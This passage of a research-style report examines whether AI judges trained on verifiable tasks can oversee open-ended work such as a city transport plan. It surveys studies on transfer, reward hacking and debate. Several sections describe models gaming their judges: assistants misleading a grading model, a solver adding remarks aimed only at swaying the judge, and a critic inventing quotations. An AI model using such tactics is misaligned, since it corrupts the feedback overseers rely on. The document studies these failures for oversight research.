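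Of the statements that Ying and colleagues used, the ethical ones come closest to questions of value. They describe behaviour that people generally recognise as right or wrong, such as giving a jury correct information. Because nearly everyone agrees about these cases, a probe could succeed by detecting either that the behaviour is right or that people would approve of it. The factual statements have a similar ambiguity, because the truth is nearly always what most people believe.

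A signal of being right would differ from a signal of agreement or approval on the questions that matter most to an overseer. A probe built from what physicists agreed on in 1880 would presumably have marked the aether as real. On the tram question, where residents disagree, a probe for approval might give a higher score to whichever route the model's training text praised more often.

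## Models trained on verifiable rewards and tested on open-ended tasks

Researchers can train a model only on questions with answer keys, then see whether its answers to open-ended tasks improve. This tests the idea behind Amodei's claim that models generalise from tasks people can verify to tasks they can't. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), usually in mathematics or code.

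The evidence is indirect because these models write answers instead of judging them. If practice on mathematics taught a model to plan ahead and check its own work, both its writing and its judging should improve, but either could improve without the other. A gain in writing therefore makes transfer to judging more plausible, but transfer is still possible without such a gain.

### Separating the questions from the reward

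Developers usually change the training questions and the reward together. They train mathematics models on mathematics questions and check the final answer, and they train chat models on users' requests and score the responses with a reward model. If the chat model writes better letters, either the questions or the reward could be responsible. The preprint *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately.

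The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. Every run used the same learning algorithm, nearly identical settings and 5,000 prompts, drawn from one of three collections or a mixture of them. The first collection held competition mathematics, and the second held questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering with some business, economics and history. Both included reference answers. The third held chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project, and had no reference answers.

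The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model that scored the whole response without using one.

The team then tested the models on 500 competition math problems (MATH500), programming tasks and two open-ended benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model's answers to 805 instructions beat GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for answer length. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 requests with those of an older GPT-4. Another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged the answers on both benchmarks. The table gives the main results as percentages.

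| Training | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
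| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On MATH500, the model trained on chat solved three fewer of the 500 problems than the model trained on mathematics. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained model scored twice as high.

### A large rise that levels off

The model's score on everyday requests rose from 4.3 to 29.9 after it trained only on competition mathematics, with a reward based solely on the final answer. This is evidence for transfer, but the same model reached 61.2 when it trained directly on everyday requests, which is a reason to doubt it.

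Part of the rise may have little to do with reasoning. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of the base model's responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training. A model that finishes its answers will win more comparisons even if its advice is no better. But showing the model well-formed answers was not enough to produce the rise. When the team trained the base model to imitate 5,000 sample conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell to 2.6.

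A better test starts from a model that already works as an assistant. Yin and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and repeated the main experiment on a larger base model. The last column of the table below is the gain from training on mathematics with a verifier divided by the gain from training on chat with a reward model. This is similar to Supervision Gap Recovered, which compares training on easy data with training on hard data.

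| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |
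| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |

Training on mathematics produced 40% to 70% of the gain from direct training in the base models, but very little of it in the model that could already hold a conversation. This suggests that much of the base models' gain came from learning to behave like assistants. The Llama result is not decisive, because mathematics training raised that model's MATH500 score by only 3.2 points, so there was little new skill to transfer.

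More training on the mathematics questions didn't help much. After 5, 10 and 15 passes through them, the 4B model scored 27.2, 29.7 and 29.9 on AlpacaEval. The model trained on chat scored 42.4, 45.1 and 61.2 at the same points and may still have been improving.

Training on far more verifiable questions didn't help either. In the 2025 General-Reasoner project, Ma and colleagues turned knowledge from many fields into questions with checkable answers and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 230,000 of them. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the model Yin trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

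This is evidence against the idea that broader training questions alone will produce transfer, at least when every question has an answer key. Broader questions added about 5 points on AlpacaEval in Yin's runs, so breadth may help a little. A different team trained General-Reasoner, so differences in method could also have masked a benefit. But if lack of breadth were the main obstacle, 46 times as many questions from many fields should have produced a visible gain.

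Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the training questions were mathematics, and 12.7 when they came from many subjects. Correct solutions to a competition problem differ in few ways that matter to a reader, so a reward for the whole response has little to distinguish them by, whereas explanations of why a bank failed can differ a great deal. The council's plans differ in almost every way that a check of the final answer would ignore.

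### Chat training that improves mathematics

Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics, was stronger. Training on the chat requests, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics, raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 79.2. Just 1,000 chat requests were enough to raise it to 76.4. The model trained on mathematics still solved slightly more of the hardest competition problems, 14.3% against 11.7% for the model trained on chat.

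The base model may already have been able to do most of this mathematics, and almost any reinforcement learning with a sensible reward may have drawn the ability out. This would fit the earlier evidence that a few easy examples bring out what a model learned in pretraining, and it would make the transfer from mathematics to chat look less specific to mathematics. Alternatively, as Yin and colleagues suggest, the reward model may have learned something about correctness from the preferences it trained on.

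Under either explanation, an overseer can't simply train on chat, because that depends on reliable human preferences, and preferences about the council's plan probably aren't reliable. Since the developer can't use the bottom row of the table, they have to ask how training on the verifiable rows would affect a model's judgment of the plan.

Verifiable training can also undo some of what a model has learned. Training the chat-trained model further on mathematics with a verifier lowered its AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2 but barely changed its Arena-Hard score. A model trained on mathematics first and chat second scored lower than the chat-only model on AlpacaEval, at 48.8, and slightly higher on Arena-Hard, at 80.3. Training on mathematics first therefore gave no consistent advantage in learning from chat.

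### A larger model and its developer's account

These models are far smaller than the systems that overseers worry about. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper later published in *Nature*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek developed a much larger reasoning model in several stages, starting from a base model with 671 billion parameters. The first version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its rewards depended only on the accuracy and format of its answers, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning.

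R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition but scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2. The finished model, R1, solved 79.8% and scored 87.6. Guo and colleagues don't give the base model's score in this comparison, so we can't tell from it how much training on verifiable rewards had raised R1-Zero's score.

Comparing two intermediate versions is more informative, because the main step between them was further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later version solved 74.0% of competition problems, up from 59.0%. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 50.1 to 55.8, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The company's researchers concluded that this training had "limited influence on user preference-oriented benchmarks". The largest jump on AlpacaEval, from 62.1 to 87.6, came in the final stage, when they added general-purpose data to the reinforcement learning.

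DeepSeek also reported paying people to produce training examples for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing. It ran reinforcement learning on these tasks for only a few hundred steps, because a model can learn to exploit a learned reward. The company evidently did not expect skill learned from mathematics to be enough for them.

Smaller open models show a similar pattern. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared well-known reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics with models of similar size that they trained on 7,500 real user requests with a reward model. Their models scored 10 to 25 points higher on average across chat and creative writing. The comparison doesn't include the mathematics models' scores before their mathematics training, so the training may still have helped them.

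The same paper bears on Leike's guess that fuzzy tasks with labels don't benefit from reasoning. Bhaskar and colleagues trained matched pairs of models that differed only in whether they wrote out their reasoning before replying. When they used their best training method on models that had first learned the format from examples, the reasoning models scored 3 to 8 points higher on average across three chat benchmarks. So reasoning can help with open-ended requests when the training reward covers them, though these requests were ordinary and Leike was writing about harder ones.

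### When a model marks the answers

A model judge produced the open-ended scores in Yin's study, and the chat benchmarks in the other studies also rely on model judges. This is partly circular, because testing whether mathematics training improves open-ended answers requires a judge that can tell good ones from bad ones, and whether developers can train such a judge is the question under investigation. A judge that rewards tidy structure will give higher scores to a model that has only become tidier, while one that can't evaluate a careful argument about borrowing will give no credit to a model that has learned to make one.

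Yin and colleagues checked their judge by having a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score three of the trained models. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, but their scores differed a lot.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, first judge | AlpacaEval 2, Gemini | Arena-Hard, first judge | Arena-Hard, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
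| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

Chat training's lead over mathematics training on AlpacaEval fell from 31 points to 13. The team did not have Gemini score the base model, so the evidence that verifiable training raised open-ended quality at all comes from one judge. Agreement between two model judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

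The results may also be biased in favour of chat training. The reward model learned from human preferences, and the judges have probably absorbed similar ones, so a model trained on the reward model's scores is partly trained on the judges' preferences. If so, the share of the gain that mathematics delivered is larger than the 45% and 71% in the table, and the levelling off is less severe.

Length doesn't explain the gap. Chat-trained models wrote longer answers on AlpacaEval, with a median of 729 tokens (words or pieces of words) against about 435 for verifier-trained models. But when the team adjusted Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, chat-trained models still led 77.0 to 62.8, though the team could adjust only for the cues it had measured.

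Human raters would remove some of the circularity. They would judge responses to a request for cheap hotels well enough, but their judgments of a ten-year plan would have the same flaws that made the question hard to supervise. None of Yin's tests involved anything like a plan, because each model gave a single, length-limited response without an extended reasoning mode.

### Tasks that come with their own score

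Tasks with measurable outcomes aren't open-ended, but they can be scored without a model judge, and they can show what kind of skill carries over from one task to another. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, which Meta dated January 2026, Liu, Guan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to act as an agent, which takes many steps to reach a goal. They trained it in one of four simulated settings (an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, household chores and a science laboratory) and tested it in the other three. A program checked whether the agent succeeded.

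Training a model in one setting usually lowered its success in the others. When the starting model had already seen examples from three of the settings, success in the other settings fell in all twelve combinations. Training on chores raised success at chores from 21.9% to 82.5%, but success fell from 38.3% to 30.5% in the shop and from 18.0% to 10.0% in the laboratory.

Surface similarity between tasks poorly predicted which training did the least damage. Laboratory tasks resemble household chores, with objects to find and pick up, yet the agent trained on the abstract box puzzle did better in the laboratory (13.0%) than the one trained on chores. Liu and colleagues found that training in settings with more information to read and longer plans to make better preserved skill in other settings. They treat this finding as tentative because they had only four settings. Similarly, how different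 mathematics problems and transport plans look as texts may be a poor measure of how well skill transfers between them.

Written reasoning also mattered for transfer. With reasoning switched off, the agent trained on chores did nearly as well at chores, but its success rate in the shop was 1.0% instead of 30.5%. The image judge that kept its skill in a new layout had also learned to write out its reasoning.

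In *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control*, a preprint, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) looked more closely at what transfers. They simulated an office building in Tokyo with a heat pump and a tank of chilled water. Every working hour, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model chose how hard to run the pump, aiming to cut carbon emissions. They calculated the long-run value of every possible choice and used these values as rewards, training on only 30 prompts. They then tested the model, without further training, on later dates, on a larger system in another region of Japan, and on a household battery with solar panels.

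| Test | Before training | After training | Best possible | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same building, later dates | 70.5 kg CO₂ | 61.2 | 60.8 | 96% |
| Larger system, another region | 85.1 kg CO₂ | 76.4 | 74.5 | 82% |
| Household battery | 218 yen | 194 | 152 | 36% |

The gain held up well when the numbers changed but the decision stayed the same. It was much smaller on the battery task. The trained model still compared its options and looked ahead, but it charged the battery before sunrise, which left less room for free solar power. Its training reward had never involved energy that is free for a few hours.

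Training also seems to have made the model more reliable without giving it a new strategy. When Shioda and colleagues drew ten responses at each step and used the best choice if any of them contained it, the untrained model produced the same schedule as the trained one.

In the test most relevant to the council, the team gave the models demand forecasts that were 5% to 12% too low during working hours, and warned them that the forecasts might be wrong. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, took the warning into account and kept some cooling in reserve. In its written reasoning, the trained model treated the forecasts as exact, as they had been in every training example. This was one scenario with one trained model, and the comparison doesn't show how the untrained version handled the warning, so the training may not have caused the failure. But mathematics problems also state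 their premises exactly, and a verifier gives no reward for doubting them. The council's two drafts rest on traffic forecasts for ten years ahead, and a judge that took those figures as given would miss much of the difference between a sound plan and a reckless one.

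## What happens to a judge when models are trained to please it

Most of the tests described so far measured a judge's static accuracy, which is its accuracy on a fixed set of answers that weren't written to score well with it. The council's developer, though, will train the drafting system on the judge's verdicts, have the judge score the new drafts, and repeat this thousands of times. The drafting system will do more of whatever scores well, so the plans will get better if sounder budgets score well, but they will fill up with a particular phrase if that phrase does.

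Researchers call the second outcome reward hacking. It comes from optimisation pressure, meaning that training other models to earn the judge's approval steers them towards answers it approves by mistake.

### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

Suppose the developer somehow knew that half of 1,000 draft transport plans were good. The judge assesses 90% of ordinary drafts correctly, but ten of the drafts share a style that it approves 95% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. When the developer trains the drafting system on the judge's verdicts, the system learns to use that style in 950 of 1,000 drafts without learning anything about transport.

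| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts in the favoured style | 1% | 95% |
| Drafts the judge approves | 50% | 93% |
| Drafts that are good | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 90% | 52% |

The flaw lowered the judge's static accuracy by less than half a point, so a test on fixed drafts would hardly have revealed it. In mathematics, the developer could use an answer key to see that the drafts had not improved. For transport plans, the developer can see only the second row, where the rise in approval from 50% to 93% looks like success.

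A judge could therefore transfer its skill well from mathematics to plans in a static test and still be a poor judge to train other models with. Its value for training depends on how easily another model can find its mistakes, which a static test doesn't measure.

### Judges that look alike on a fixed test

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges' results on static tests with what happened when assistants were trained on their verdicts. They used general chat requests, which have no answer key, so they had a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9 and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, then trained three small assistants on the smaller judges' verdicts. Finally, the large model scored the assistants' answers to 1,000 new requests.

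Some of the judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, and some of those had learned by copying the large model's reasoning. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement with the large model.

| Judge | Agreement with the large model | Did the assistants keep scoring well with the large model? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, given marking criteria | 89.7 | No |
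| 8B, reasons, learned from scores only | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasons, copied the large model's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasons, copied the large model's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. Of two judges with almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, one failed and the other did not. In the failures, the assistants got nearly full marks from the judge used to train them, while the large model rated them lower and lower. Bigger judges without reasoning only delayed the failure.

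The assistants in the last two rows earned the large model's high scores by misleading it, so those scores do not show that judges that reason succeeded. The team discovered this by reading the answers, and saw the same behaviour throughout the 100 they checked by hand. The behaviour also misled a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing portion of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as judge, an assistant with 8 billion parameters beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above several far more capable systems. The large model still gave high scores after the team rewrote its instructions to warn it about the behaviour.

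The stronger, independent judge shared the weakness, which is bad news for a developer without an answer key, because checking results with such a judge is the obvious safeguard. The outcome depended on the starting model, since two other assistants trained in the same way scored lower on the public benchmark. But the team discovered the problem only because people can tell at a glance whether an assistant has answered an ordinary request, which they can't do with a ten-year plan.

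A less accurate judge can train better models. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on open-ended medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. The judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With the stronger of their two judges, the ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than the true-or-false marks did in all four settings, yet models trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons.

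The training method compares eight answers to the same question and learns from the differences in their scores. True-or-false marks often produce ties, from which the model learns nothing, and ratings break those ties. The gains were small, for example from 0.261 to 0.269 on a health benchmark. The reference labels were majority votes of three models, one of which also graded the final results, so accuracy here means agreement with other models. Still, a developer who chose between these two versions by static accuracy would usually have picked the less useful one.

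### Reward rises while accuracy falls

In mathematics, researchers can track reward hacking throughout training because they can withhold the answer key from training and use it only to measure the result. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition-style problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and they kept its weights fixed. It gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that approved it.

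Working alone, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

Training on the judge's approval at first raised the solver's accuracy on the test problems, which peaked at 72.6%. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to take shortcuts, write in an authoritative tone and declare problems flawed. It also learned to add remarks that served only to influence the judge, and by 60% of the way through training nearly every solution contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

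A developer with an answer key could have stopped training at the peak. Without one, a developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising after the peak, so training for longer seems to help.

The team tried two easier judging tasks, and neither prevented this. In one, the judge saw two solutions side by side and picked the better one. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than the one that scored solutions singly. In the other, the solver had to lay out its work in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. The side-by-side test was only preliminary, but the council has the same arrangement in mind for its two drafts.

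The team also repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. A solver rewarded by the answer key then did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for a solver rewarded by the judge, so what it had learned about earning approval carried over to new problems more easily. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one, but they say they don't yet understand the gap.

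If they are right, the skill most likely to transfer from proofs to plans is pleasing the judge. If a developer trained one system on both with the same judge, habits the system learned on proofs could also win approval for its plans.

### Adding a critic

The same team tested debate as a remedy. The solver wrote a solution, a critic wrote an objection, and the judge read both before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both parts and learned from both.

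| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the answer key, or about 45%. The comparison used three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with the answer key, and the team warns that its statistics overstate its confidence because they treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The team considers it more important that, with a critic, accuracy levelled off after its peak instead of falling, so a developer who couldn't tell when accuracy peaked would lose little by training past that point.

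The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its objections grew long, it won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The team got its results by limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton that accompanies the paper, reports that even then the critic used bold type, capitals and demands that the judge reject the solution. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely later, because it was rewarded for objecting.

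Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard this as a failure in itself. After training, they would discard the critic and use only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. In their view, it may even lie, as long as the solver learns to write solutions that withstand its criticism. They are less comfortable with the word limit, which may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. A critic of the council's plan would have about 150 words to show why one borrowing clause could bankrupt the city.

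When the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy nearly back to the level the ordinary judge had reached with a critic and no reply, even though both sides had become more theatrical.

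In another experiment, the team froze the solver and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the team rewarded it for that, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. It could evidently recognise correct solutions but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic. Better critics alone may not help the council much if its judge can't recognise a good objection.

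One successful set of runs also doesn't establish how widely the remedy works. According to Kenton and colleagues, another team trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and saw accuracy rise while exploitation of the judge got worse. The judge in the DeepMind experiments had no special training in judging, so those experiments don't show whether training a judge on verifiable questions would make it harder to exploit.

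### Debates before anyone trains the debaters

Earlier experiments mostly tested whether a debate helps a judge reach the right verdict, without training the debaters on that verdict. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback, where a person likewise hears only one side.

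In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and models of equal or lesser ability judged. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

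Debate did not always improve on letting the judge answer the question alone. It helped on reading tasks where the debaters could see a passage and the judge could not, though a judge that read the passage did better. On the other tasks, debate gave intermediate judges little or no benefit, did not help the weakest judge, and hurt the judge that was as capable as the debaters.

Debate was more useful against confident mistakes. When the arguing model could choose its own answer, a judge who heard only a consultant was equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing wrong answers, but somewhat less likely to accept right ones. That is probably a good tradeoff for training, since approving a wrong answer teaches the model the mistake.

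The 2024 team also suspected that their judges were unused to the task, since developers mostly train models to answer questions rather than to weigh two sides of an argument. They recommended training judges on debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies about short stories. Before training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. Afterwards it was more accurate and better calibrated.

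They then froze the judge and trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win debates in front of it. On 433 questions about stories the judge could not read, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such gain. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

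The debaters' skills also worked on an untrained judge, GPT-4o. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Arnesen and colleagues think this suggests that the debaters had found generally useful arguments, while the consultants had found quirks of one judge. That is plausible here, but the assistants that Liu's team trained show that a trick can also work on several judges, so the rise in accuracy is better evidence in this experiment.

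Much of debate's advantage in this study came from judges hearing both sides. Judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when they read two opposing consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 77% with debaters, so rebuttal seemed to add little. Training and testing used the same kind of stories, so the study doesn't show that a judge trained on debates about stories would judge debates on other subjects well.

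George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to judge debates between GPT-4o debaters, a stronger model, on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. Arnesen et al. cite the result as preliminary evidence that debate can work beyond reading comprehension. It adds another subject in which a trained judge can supervise stronger debaters, but every question had a known answer, and the judge was trained on the same kind of debate it later judged.

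### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where a program can mark every answer. One model proposed an answer, and another copy of it chose whether to agree or disagree. They compared the judge's verdicts after hearing both models with its verdicts after hearing only the proposer argue. The table gives the gains in points of macro-F1, and its last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer itself.

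| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

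Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised what the two sides had said instead of checking it. In the three successes, most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. Further rounds after the first objection changed almost nothing.

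Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles alone, yet it gained 14 points from a critic. So a judge can use an objection even on a puzzle it could not have solved, which is encouraging for an overseer. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 rewrite, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and described the condition as a threshold of ability that the judge must reach. This resembles the threshold that Irving and Askell suspected, although five model pairings are too few to locate it.

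These experiments measured verdicts but did not train anything on them. A critic that helps the judge in this setting may, once it is rewarded for winning, become the kind of critic DeepMind had to restrain.

### Whether debate makes transfer less necessary

Supporters of debate can accept that judging skill transfers poorly and still argue that the judge needs little of it. If a debate narrows to one line of the budget, as in the water mains example, the judge only has to read that line correctly. Training on mathematics plausibly helps with that, because the judge needs the habit of checking a specific claim more than it needs knowledge of transport.

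Elasky's team hope that debate can break "a fuzzy judgment into smaller objections, assumptions, and local claims", but they treat this as an open question. For example, a critic could point out a flawed assumption about cause and effect hidden in a proposed experiment. The team say their results motivate the idea but don't establish it. Their finding about judges that stop checking suggests that checking might be a skill worth training on verifiable questions, since a judge that checks objections to programs may also check objections to budgets.

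Some of the smaller points are still judgement calls. The dispute about the water mains might come down to whether a contingency line covers the cost, which the judge can check. But a dispute about ridership comes down to a forecast for ten years ahead, and one about the route comes down to how much the city owes its poorest district. Breaking up the question isolates these points, but the judge is no better trained to decide them.

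The debaters also choose which points to dispute. Suppose 70% of debates about plans end on a point the judge can check, where it is right 95% of the time, and the rest end on judgement calls, where it is right 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.55, or 83%. If training then teaches the debaters that a weak case is easier to win on judgement calls, and 80% of debates end there, the judge's accuracy falls to 63%, even though it is as good at each kind of point as before.

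The DeepMind critic did something like this when it learned to quibble over ambiguous wording in problems. This seldom won it a majority of the votes in mathematics, because the problems are nearly always clear. The tactic might work more often on a transport plan, which contains many more ambiguities.

If one draft leaves out the cost of the water mains, an honest opponent in a debate gains by keeping the judge's attention on that omission, and only the draft's defender gains by changing the subject. Debate should therefore be fairly good at exposing drafts with a checkable flaw. It helps less when both drafts are free of such flaws and differ only in their forecasts and priorities. A capable drafting system is likely to produce drafts like these after a few rounds of training.

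A judge that finds a flaw may still not know the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues noticed this even in mathematics, where their judge had to rule on the final answer. A faulty step didn't prove the answer wrong, so the judge might still have to work out the answer itself. A judge of plans would also have to decide how much each flaw matters, and one that only counted errors would do worse with a critic that pointed out more of them.

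Testing any of this on plans is again hard because plans have no answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as a substitute for the truth on fuzzy tasks. Liu and colleagues had used such a model, and the assistants fooled it. Anthropic's debate team proposed a safer test in 2023: freeze a trained judge and train only the debaters on a new task. None of the experiments described here combined all of those steps. DeepMind trained debaters against a frozen judge but did not train the judge, while Arnesen and his co-authors trained the judge but used only one kind of question.

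## Evidence from human judges and experts

Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the classical model of structured expert judgement in the 1980s. An analyst tests experts on questions with known answers, then gives more weight to those who did well when combining their answers to questions that nobody can yet check. Officials on the Caribbean island of Montserrat relied partly on this method when they repeatedly had to decide how dangerous a volcano was during its on-and-off eruptions from 1995 to 2018.

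The experts learn nothing from this test, since the analyst only uses it to choose among them. The method's record therefore can't show transfer in the strict sense, but it is relevant to coupling, the claim that a judge who ranks high on verifiable questions will also rank high on unverifiable ones. Psychologists have separately studied whether practice on one kind of question improves people's judgement on another.

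### Scoring the experts

Cooke calls the questions with known answers seed questions and draws them from the experts' own field. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness. The analysts told 48 experts that US inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and asked how many were positive; the answer was 200.

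Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure for each quantity. If an expert's figures are right, about 5% of the true values will fall below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high figures, and 5% above the high one.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits these shares. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula. Over the four intervals, the analyst adds up

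2N × s × ln(s ÷ p)

where N is the number of seed questions, p is the expected share of true values in the interval and s is the actual share. The score is the probability that an expert with perfect figures would get a total at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means the record fits well.

To calculate the information score, the analyst sets a background range wide enough to cover every expert's figures, then adds up p × ln(p ÷ w) across the intervals between an expert's figures and the ends of the range. Here p is the probability the expert assigns to an interval, and w is the share of the background range that the interval takes up. The calculation doesn't use the true values, so experts can raise their scores by putting their three figures closer together.

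Suppose three transport engineers each answer ten seed questions about finished tram lines. To keep the arithmetic simple, the background range is 0 to 100 for every question, and each engineer gives the same three figures each time.

| Engineer | Figures given | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 79% |
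| Second | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Third | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 1% |

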